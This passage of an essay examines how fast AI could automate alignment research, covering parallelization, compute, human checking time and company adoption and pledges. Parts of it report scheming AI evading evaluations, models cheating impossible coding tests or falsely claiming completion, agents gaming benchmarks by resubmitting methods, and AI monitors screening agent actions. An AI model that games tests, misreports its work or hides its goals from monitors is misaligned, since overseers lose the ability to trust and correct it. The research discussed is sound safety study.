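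growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances, and λ measures how well research can be divided among researchers. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1 and raises it by about 40% if λ is 0.5. The blogger assumes that 100 times as many researchers work 10 to 20 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ between 0.5 and 0.65.

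The paper applies the formula to technology as a whole. Under an assumption about the growth of AI research effort that it presents as conservative, a decade brings more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress. That is an average speed-up of about 30 times, well short of the 100 to 500 times that the blogger wanted within three months.

Whatever the value of λ, the formula sets no upper limit on the rate of progress, so enough researchers could make a century of progress in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, rejects this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again.

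Trammell therefore adds a ceiling. Effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that present tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. He calls these tools parallelization technology and gives the example of Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents on one project. Suppose present tools can coordinate at most 20,000 researchers and λ is 0.5. Going from 1,000 researchers to 20,000 then makes research about 4.5 times faster. Going on to 100,000 adds nothing, though the usual formula predicts research ten times faster than with 1,000.

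Better tools raise the ceiling, and Trammell distinguishes three cases according to how fast they improve once AI does the research:

1. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
2. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, only less sharply.
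3. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

He doesn't say which case is true, and stresses that such limits may not even delay an acceleration. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything existing ones know. He expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. *From AGI to ASI* also calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference.

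Similarity between AI copies can slow research, however. Trammell observes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because all the Einsteins would have had the same blind spots. Today's models are far more alike than the members of a human team. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but a developer whose human-level period lasts a few months has to work with the variety it has at the start.

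Trammell writes about AI research in general, so a low ceiling slows the building of stronger AI too. It lengthens both the human-level period and the time alignment research needs. This hurts bootstrapping only if alignment research is harder to divide among copies than capabilities research. Soares's readers raised the same question, and some suspected that building powerful AI requires few long stretches of sequential work because scaling up present methods may be enough. If they are right, adding copies helps capabilities more than alignment, and the gap widens as the number of copies grows.

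According to Trammell, the key quantity has "barely been studied". He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and recording when extra agents start to repeat each other's work. The same test could work on Anthropic's problem of getting a weak model to supervise a strong one, because that problem has a clear score. It would measure how divisible one alignment problem is, but it would reveal little about problems that have no score.

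### Experiments, computing power and ideas

There seems to be no published figure for how much of alignment research is waiting for experiments. Trammell explains that some waiting is unavoidable because a training run consists partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. A company with more chips can therefore run more experiments at once, but it can't make each one finish sooner. Only technical advances such as faster chips can do that.

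In a hypothetical project of 30 experiments, the design of each depends on the result of the one before. Each takes three days to run, and a human researcher then needs a week to study the result and plan the next, so the project takes 300 days. An AI that thinks 50 times faster would do the week's work in about three and a half hours and finish the project in 94 days. That is only about three times faster, because the experiments still take 90 days to run.

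A developer can save some of that time by using more computing power to run follow-up experiments before it knows which one it will need. If each result could lead to any of five next experiments, the developer can run the first experiment, all five possible second ones and all 25 possible third ones at once. It then completes three steps in the time of one, but runs 31 experiments instead of three. A fourth step brings the total to 156. The method fails when a result calls for an experiment the developer didn't anticipate.

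Some alignment research needs little work done in sequence. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. Their best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures while largely preserving the models' general ability. A developer could give each failure to a different group of agents, so these problems are close to Soares's short pieces. Chen, Wen and Kirchner concede that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up overall progress towards aligned AI.

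The weak-supervisor project was also cheap, but its method didn't carry over cleanly to larger models. Tests on models of the size Anthropic sells need more chips and usually more time, so computing power may matter most at the end, when a developer has to show that a result holds for the system it wants to align.

Developers can partly choose how much computing power alignment gets. At Anthropic, safety got about 6% of research computing in July, so moving the rest to safety would give it about 16 times as much without new chips. No company is likely to go that far, but a developer that had paused its capabilities work could go part of the way. The extra computing power wouldn't speed up a long chain of reasoning in the same way, because each step depends on the one before.

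Chips that are running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Reducing the compute needed to run a model eases the competition for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers, whereas a more capable model adds no labour but raises the limit on what research can achieve. A developer that pauses at Min-H could in principle keep reducing the compute the same model needs and so run more copies each month, but the benefit would depend on having enough work that the copies can do in parallel. The paper also describes a scenario in which AI takes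 over human tasks too slowly, so the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of all research. In alignment, those tasks could include checking results and any theory that AI can't do.

A shortage of ideas may limit alignment research more than a shortage of chips. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is harder to automate because experiments and formal proofs can't test it well. He would first have AI do a huge amount of the research that these methods can test, then use the results to automate the conceptual work safely. The conceptual work probably contains the longest pieces, but under this plan it starts last, when the human-level period may be nearly over.

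A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubts that empirical and conceptual work can be separated so neatly. The commenter thinks some of the empirical alignment research Carlsmith has in mind probably doesn't measure what the researchers believe it measures, and that finding the faulty studies takes conceptual work. An AI company might then run a thousand experiments on deception in a month and find that its test for deception detected something else. It would have to work out a better concept of deception before more experiments were worth running, and extra copies of the AI would mostly have to wait for it.

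## Time to check what the AI produces

If a test for deception is faulty, somebody has to notice. The AI may notice, but unless a developer can be sure of that, people have to read the results and decide whether they support the AI's claims. Running more copies of the AI doesn't make people read faster, so checking could limit the speed of alignment research even after AI can do everything else.

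The formula for the time needed treats checking as part of C, a block of months that comes after the research. That describes a single inspection at the end. If people check every result before others build on it, checking time grows with the workload and limits the speed-up. Suppose that all alignment researchers stop doing research and only check what AI produces. Let q be the time needed to check a piece of research, as a share of the time a person would need to do it, and let p be the share of pieces that pass. Then, roughly,

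speed-up of checked research = at most p / q

A working year has about 250 days. If all of the AI's work passes, a tenfold speed-up leaves people 25 days to check what would have taken one of them a year, and a hundredfold speed-up leaves two and a half days. If only a quarter of the work passes, people have to check four pieces for each one they keep, so the time to check each piece falls to about six days at the tenfold speed-up and five hours at the hundredfold.

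The table applies this to the blogger's guess that 25 to 125 years of work remain.

| Time to check a year's worth of research, if all of it passes | Speed-up | 25 years of work takes | 125 years of work takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 10 times | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 8 days | 30 times | 10 months | about 4 years |
| 2.5 days | 100 times | 3 months | 15 months |

The tenfold speed-up is one author's guess at what is possible while people still check the work, and it doesn't seem to be based on any measurement. The blogger thought a three-month deadline would require at least a hundredfold speed-up.

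### Judging the work or judging its source

A reader can check a textbook on string theory by working through its claims, or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and most checking combines them. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent it, so the same alibi would be weaker evidence.

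Judging output takes time for every result, while judging the process takes a lot of time once for each AI system. The verdict then applies to everything that system produces. A developer with strong evidence that its AI does careful, honest work could read a small part of the output and trust the rest. Researchers already treat their colleagues this way, but such evidence is harder to get for AI.

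Carlsmith describes two ways to get evidence about how an AI behaves on tasks people can't grade. One is to study how its behavior changes as tasks get harder. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train an AI on level one, test it on level two, and use the result as evidence about level three. The other is to look inside the network for signs of what the AI is trying to do. A scheming AI can undermine the first method by behaving well wherever it expects people to be able to grade it. It might also undermine the second, if it can manipulate its own internal states.

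AI can also help people judge output, for example by breaking a question into smaller ones or by having two AIs argue opposite sides. Carlsmith thinks this help probably has a limit. A crowd of untrained online workers probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, however well the AIs debated. That limit matters less for the first automated researchers, which only have to match top human experts.

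How long checking takes also depends on the kind of research. Many results in capabilities research can be judged by whether a score rose. Results in physics and biology are harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics have settled many disputes there. In philosophy, or in forecasting the distant future, people think and argue, and no answer arrives in time to show who was right. Carlsmith calls this last type conceptual research, and he defines it by how people check it, regardless of the kind of thinking that went into it. General relativity, one of Soares's examples of long theoretical work, is not conceptual research by this definition, because mathematics and observation could test it. A theory can therefore take one person decades to develop and still be fairly quick to check.

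Much of today's alignment research is empirical, and Carlsmith thinks this work can be checked about as well as biology or physics. Experiments on AI models also have the advantage of running at computer speed. Other parts of alignment research are conceptual, such as identifying threats that nobody can test yet, planning an overall strategy, or arguing that a system is safe.

His proposal to do the checkable work first depends on using that work to improve checking. A developer could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory, can recover those results with the AI's help under a given oversight method. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether the method helps people who had missed the mistakes find them. For forecasting, they could train an AI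 on data up to some past date and grade its predictions about what happened next. Each experiment tests a checking method on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it for open questions.

Carlsmith says such tests are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because experts there agree less about what counts as good work. Even so, he is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he grants that someone still has to combine the evidence into a judgement of risk, which is partly conceptual work.

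### How AI that isn't scheming could still mislead people

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about that step in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They examine a form of bootstrapping in which each round of research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next generation of AI is to be scheming. The developer deploys the new AI only if that estimate is low enough. They argue that even if the first AI in the chain isn't scheming, the developer could still end up confident in a dangerous system.

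Bowkis and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can directly measure whether a powerful AI is aligned, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, small models deliberately made misaligned, or signals inside the network, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system. That judgement has no clear criteria, and people may repeatedly get it wrong in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks".

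Putting the evidence together is another such task, and it can go wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that its next AI is scheming, and ten papers then each test the AI. A trustworthy AI always passes each test, while a scheming one passes half the time. The AI passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do, the theory has a one-in-five chance of being false, and every AI passes the tests if it is false. The probability of scheming is then about 17%. A developer that overlooked the shared theory would underestimate this probability by a factor of more than a hundred.

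Human research has the same weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find:

- Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't make. It might save a test for scheming under a file name that contains the word "scheming", which reveals the purpose to the model under test, and a reviewer might never think to look there.
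- Copies of one model share the same training, so their mistakes tend to coincide.
- AI produces far more research, which means more errors in total, more hidden connections between results, and more pressure on reviewers to hurry.
- Some arguments about superintelligence may use concepts that people can't follow.

Today's models already misreport their work. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 claimed it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as people give AI work that is harder to verify.

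Most sciences recover from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a developer that wrongly decides its next AI is safe may discover the mistake only when the AI does something catastrophic. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI has to do these judgement tasks reliably the first time, and that training on human ratings can't ensure this, because human approval is a poor guide to correctness on such tasks.

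They see two possible remedies, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train AI on related tasks that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. Nobody can grade the harder task, so it is hard to know whether the skill has carried over. Alternatively, developers could use debate and similar methods to split a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still divide experts, and existing methods have no good way to recombine answers that depend on one another.

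Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to practise on questions where somebody knows the answer. They suggest using finished research that the AI hasn't seen, and problems that only an expert can grade. They also propose an exercise in which one team prompts an AI to hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The two sides disagree mostly about how much doing well in these exercises would prove about questions that nobody can grade. Neither side has data on that yet, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often the failure they describe would occur.

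If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the formula p / q is too optimistic because it counts every checked result as correct. A reviewer who shares the author's mistaken assumption won't find the error by spending twice as long on the review.

### What checking has cost so far

People hardly slow research down when a computer can check the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study of ten alignment failures, shows this most clearly. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open model with it for about half an hour, and receive a score from three to five benchmarks. A separate program calculated the score, rejected methods that damaged the model's general ability, and kept one benchmark hidden for a final test.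 For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

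The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. An AI monitor read each program before it ran, and other AI monitors later searched the agents' records for cheating, which they confirmed in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The count includes only cheating that Claude caught in other copies of Claude, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to hide. The agents also tended to settle on the same approach. On sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's false belief, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique. If that technique had a flaw the benchmarks couldn't detect, nearly all the results would share it. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of correlation.

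People did their part of the checking in advance by choosing and validating the benchmarks. The cost comparison of about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher doesn't include that work. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They also expect progress to slow on harder failures that appear only when an AI works for days, because each experiment would take much longer than half an hour.

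They also ran a small trial of bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, while an automated audit graded each attempt. The corrected model scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the scores are little evidence of whether the corrected model was aligned in other ways.

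Checking took far more work when the research had no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

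The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, dropped them after small, weak experiments, and wrote up the failures as findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same faults appeared.

Grading each paper took days and needed an expert on the exact question, which is why the study covers only two. Unclear prose made grading harder, and one reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". The study doesn't report q. In an invented example where the original authors needed six months for their paper and three days to grade the agent's, q is about 2.4%, which would allow a speed-up of around 40 if every paper passed. Neither paper passed, so p was zero for these two projects, and AI produced no checked research at any speed.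 The reviewers also had the unusual advantage of having spent months on the same question, and confirming that a good paper is right probably takes longer than rejecting a bad one. However, two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models may do better.

Software companies have already had to decide what to do when AI produces more than people can check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them). By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

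The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company kept up largely by checking less of the code by hand. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Careful human checking therefore grew little faster than the number of reviewers, as the formula assumes.

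Checking less did no visible harm. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed stable, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and don't capture how easy the code will be to maintain. Mistakes also matter less in ordinary software than in alignment research, because a company can usually undo a bad change. AI did not make each check quicker either. With the author, month and size of the change held constant, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to adoption.

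Evidence from open-source projects points in the same direction, with some disagreement about the size of the effect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organizations, people reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no sign of AI involvement. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the code. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes co-written by people and AI closed without explicit review. When people do review AI code, it may take more rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code, but He and colleagues found no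 difference at their company.

All of these studies of code measure how much checking people did, not how much the work needed. They suggest that a developer in a hurry will let the share of checked work fall before it lets the research slow down. Its apparent speed-up would then be far higher than ten, but much of the work would be unchecked.

### What would make checking faster

Formal proofs take people the least time to check. If an AI writes a proof in a language that a computer can verify, people don't have to read it, however long it is. They still have to decide whether the theorem matches the claim they want proved. Carlsmith counts formal methods among the strongest ways to check research, but considers them less central than experiments to most current alignment work. Researchers are still trying to formally define ideas as basic as agency, so probably only a small part of a safety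 assessment could take this form soon.

AI reviewers could help by shortening the time people spend on each piece, which lowers q, or by removing bad work before people see it, which raises p. Suppose a quarter of AI papers are good and an AI reviewer discards half of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Two in five of the papers people check are then good, instead of one in four, so the possible speed-up rises by 60% even though each paper takes as long to check as before.

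In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it was generally more lenient than the experts, and it listed fatal problems beside minor ones as if they mattered equally. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one. AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the AI whose work they check.

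People could also read less if AI condensed its work well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI could periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it has learned. To grade the new studies, a separate AI would read only them and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. A smaller set of studies would also have fewer hidden connections for people to find. However, new studies that repeated a mistake in the originals could still get a high grade.

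Sampling saves the most time, because the number of results people need to check hardly depends on how many the AI produces. If 1% of results contain a serious error, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the AI produced ten thousand results or a million. With ten thousand results, though, 100 would be faulty and the sample would contain about three of them. A developer can use sampling to estimate roughly how often its AI makes serious errors, but it has to find the other 97 or so faulty results some other way. It could start by looking for what the three have in common.

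The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize an error when they see one. If they recognize only half of the errors, they need a sample about twice as large. If they never recognize a particular kind of error, no sample is large enough. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave behind errors of this kind. Sampling also works poorly when a single bad result can do great harm, as a flaw in the main test for scheming could. Reviewers would have to check every result of that importance and sample only the rest.

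AI can sometimes keep doing research while people check its results. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which people read the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. The drawback is that an error can spoil later work before anyone finds it. If research runs at a hundred times the human pace and a check takes three weeks, AI will have done almost six years' worth of research at the human pace by the time people discover that an early result was wrong. However, the AI could redo all of it in another three weeks.

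The developer can't start over in the same way after deploying a stronger AI based on a mistaken safety assessment. People have to finish checking whatever the assessment depends on before deployment, and the research can't move past this last check until they do.

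## Time for organizations to put AI researchers to work

An alignment method that passes every check has no effect until somebody trains the next model with it. Adoption is the other part of C in the formula for the time needed. There is also a delay at the start, because a new model can't do alignment research until its developer has decided what it may access and given it resources to work with. Most of these delays look routine, but waiting for one quarterly budget meeting could use up three of the four months that the pause lasted in the invented timeline.

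### Six delays

Before AI researchers start work, the developer has to settle what each agent may read, change and run. Alignment research on a new model needs the company's training code and the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and a thief or a scheming AI would want the same things. Anthropic already does this on a large scale. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Software screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system read the records afterwards and passed about 50 serious cases a week to people, according to Business Today.

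Screening also uses chips. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) covers the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. If a 20% overhead applied to all of a laboratory's research, the same chips would do about a sixth less of it. A laboratory can build the screening early and tune it on weaker models, but it can't decide how far to trust a model that doesn't exist yet, so the newest model can't be given access until it has been tested.

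Agents also need a place to run experiments and a way to tell whether they worked. A laboratory can prepare benchmarks for every failure it knows about, as Anthropic did for its study of ten alignment failures. Failures that first appear in the new model need new tests, which someone has to write during the human-level period.

Staff have to learn to direct agents, but for programming this seems to take weeks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before and after they adopted AI tools. With agents that work alongside the programmer, coding activity was about 115% higher in the first ten weeks, 90% higher in the next ten and 109% higher in the ten after that. People trying out a new tool may have inflated the early figure, but activity did not climb steadily over the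 next twenty weeks. Among the earliest users of Anthropic's Claude Code, the gain rose sharply when a better model came out. But directing a hundred agents on a question whose answers can't be scored is harder than directing one on a program, and people can learn where a new model's judgement fails only by working with it.

Computing power can arrive late because companies budget for it. OpenAI reassessed its allocations every quarter in 2023 and 2024, so a team that discovered a need just after the meeting had to wait or ask for an exception. More agents are of limited use without more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's for software progress:

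speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If a new model multiplies the labour of an alignment team by ten while its chips stay the same, the team works only about 3.5 times faster. This estimate comes from a formula for AI research in general, and theoretical alignment work probably needs fewer chips. Still, reserving chips is one of the easiest things to do beforehand.

Internal approval is harder to estimate, since companies publish little about how long it takes. Somebody has to decide that a new method is good enough to change a model customers will use and doesn't make the model worse at something else. A company can set the decision-makers, criteria and deadline in advance, but the evidence they need comes later.

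The last delay is building the method into a production training run, which trains a model the company means to use or sell. Engineers have to fit the method to the company's training code, check that it doesn't interfere with the rest of the training, and test it at full size, where it may fail, as the weak-supervisor method partly did. Then they have to wait for the next run, which may come soon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. A method used late in training might be included in a run within a month or two, but one that changes the first and largest stage could have to wait much longer. Engineers can practice these steps on current models, but the full-size test has to wait for the new one.

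### The 18-month estimate

johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, put a number on the whole journey. This forum author estimated that at any given time it would take about 18 months to implement the best current alignment idea, run some basic tests and deploy it. He added that it would probably take less than six months, and that the larger figure allows for the way plans overrun. He was arguing that researchers should keep looking for better ideas unless powerful AI is less than about 18 months away, so that it hardly matters to their choice of project whether it is ten years off or a hundred.

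Another forum member, Thane Ruthenis, asked where the number came from. johnswentworth replied that fairly complicated software projects generally take that long, and that those that take longer have usually run into unsolved research problems or bad management. A reader called sudo observed that this makes 18 months an upper bound, and johnswentworth agreed. sudo also argued that if powerful AI is close, shortening the gap should be a priority, for example by paying engineers to put today's best idea into production models. Jack R asked whether AI would take over some of the deployment work first, and johnswentworth accepted that the figure would then fall.

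The estimate is a rule of thumb from software engineering. It assumes a competent team and an idea that already works, and it covers putting one idea into a model, whereas bootstrapping requires doing this for every generation. Even six months is too long in the hypothetical timeline. If the AI finishes its method in month 17, halfway through the pause, the method won't be in a model until month 23, three months after people have lost the ability to supervise AI.

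Developers have adopted their own agents much faster than this. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. In October, staff reported twelvefold speed-ups with the company's most capable internal model, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The timing of the reports is more informative than the size of the speed-ups. If the staff meant one of the three unreleased models, they were using it within about four months of the end of its training, and perhaps within weeks.

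That speed is a fair guide to how long access, tools and learning will take, but a poor guide to approval and production training. An engineer can discard an agent's bad suggestion in a minute, but a method already trained into a model can't be removed that quickly. The engineers also wanted the agents themselves, while a team waiting for chips or approval depends on whether other people want its work.

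### Whether companies would use the AI for alignment

A company that cares more about other work can delay alignment research without refusing it, by granting access late, holding the chips until next quarter or leaving approvals until last.

One reason to expect this is that companies already employ many researchers of human ability and put only a small minority of them on alignment. Critics ask why, if it will make sense later to give most human-level AIs alignment work, it doesn't make sense to give most human researchers that work now. On this view, companies will probably assign AIs the way they have assigned people. Competition makes a later change less likely, because when the leader reaches human-level AI, the second company will be only a few months behind, and the leader will have the same reason not to slow down that it has now.

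Defenders answer that priorities can reasonably change when the danger does. They say today's AI isn't dangerous enough to justify moving most researchers to alignment, while human-level AI nearly will be. This argument is consistent, but it can't be tested until it is too late to matter. Critics reply that a company planning such a switch could make its plan believable by moving some researchers now. The record is mixed. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to, Constantin reports.

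A different reply is that the share of resources spent on alignment may not have to rise. If a company spends 5% on alignment before and after automation, and AI speeds up all research equally, alignment keeps its present pace relative to capabilities. Alignment might even gain if a shortage of chips slows capabilities research more. But by Greenblatt and Larsen's rough rule, safety work runs only about five times faster when general AI research labour runs fifteen times faster. To keep the present balance, which may itself be inadequate, a company would have to give safety about three times its present share of agents and chips. At Anthropic that means going from 6% of research computing to about 18%, and more if much of the extra work has to be done in sequence.

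The argument from competition also depends on extra safety computing coming out of capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research doesn't change the dates of capability milestones, so the company gives up sales rather than its lead. With Gan's baseline numbers, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The starting risks are assumptions, so these figures show only how the model behaves. Sales also pay for the next chips, so a company that gave up many sales would probably lose some of its lead eventually. Gan finds that committing a share of chips before anyone knows what the safety technology will be has little downside,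 unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That exception may be common, since hands-on alignment work resembles other machine-learning research.

### The 20% pledge and what companies commit now

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team and pledged to devote to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never got anything close to this. The team relied on its regular quarterly budget, and OpenAI routinely refused its requests for "flex" computing, the extra chips available between budget meetings. In 2026 Tech Brew relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

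Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about whether the shortage began before or after Sutskever's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. But Leike complained publicly about a lack of computing power when he resigned. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, and later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general rather than to that team.

The wording was ambiguous. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The phrase "secured to date" also tied the amount to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year and it gave safety 5% of the 2023 amount annually, it could have kept its promise while safety's share fell to about 0.6% of its chips by the fourth year.

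No leading developer seems to have made a comparable pledge since. Anthropic's 6% measures one week in July 2026. Soni notes that it leaves out work that advances safety and capabilities equally, which Anthropic counts as capabilities work. Anthropic promises to publish such figures regularly and plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company to verify them, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Outsiders could then see if the share fell, but this doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular share. Other companies have retreated from safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report card on nine companies from an institute that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, in which existential safety was the industry's weakest category.

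Outsiders have proposed replacements. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants companies to commit to devoting 25% of their computing power to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear plants, where safety takes at least 20% to 30% of the capital cost. The 205 trigger looks late, though. ptd treats five points as one doubling of the length of task AI can do, so the remaining 36 points are about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, models would reach 205 in early 2029, nearly a year after OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. ptd also concedes that 25% is far too little that close to top-expert-dominating AI, which corresponds to a score of 210 in one model.

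Any such promise needs a way to catch a company that breaks it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job they run on their chips, label each one as capabilities or other work, publish the split perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities. They think a company could cheat the basic version, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, an auditor could distinguish a 25% share from a 10% share, but could hardly distinguish 6% from zero.

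### How gains shrink on the way to a finished product

A company that gave its alignment agents all the chips they could use might still see little of their work in its next model. Demirer and colleagues studied this problem in software. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier who hadn't, and followed the effect from lines of code to releases, the finished versions that developers publish. The same comparison for coding tools without AI found very small effects, which suggests that the method doesn't simply pick out busy people.

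| What they counted | Output after adopting all the AI tools, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
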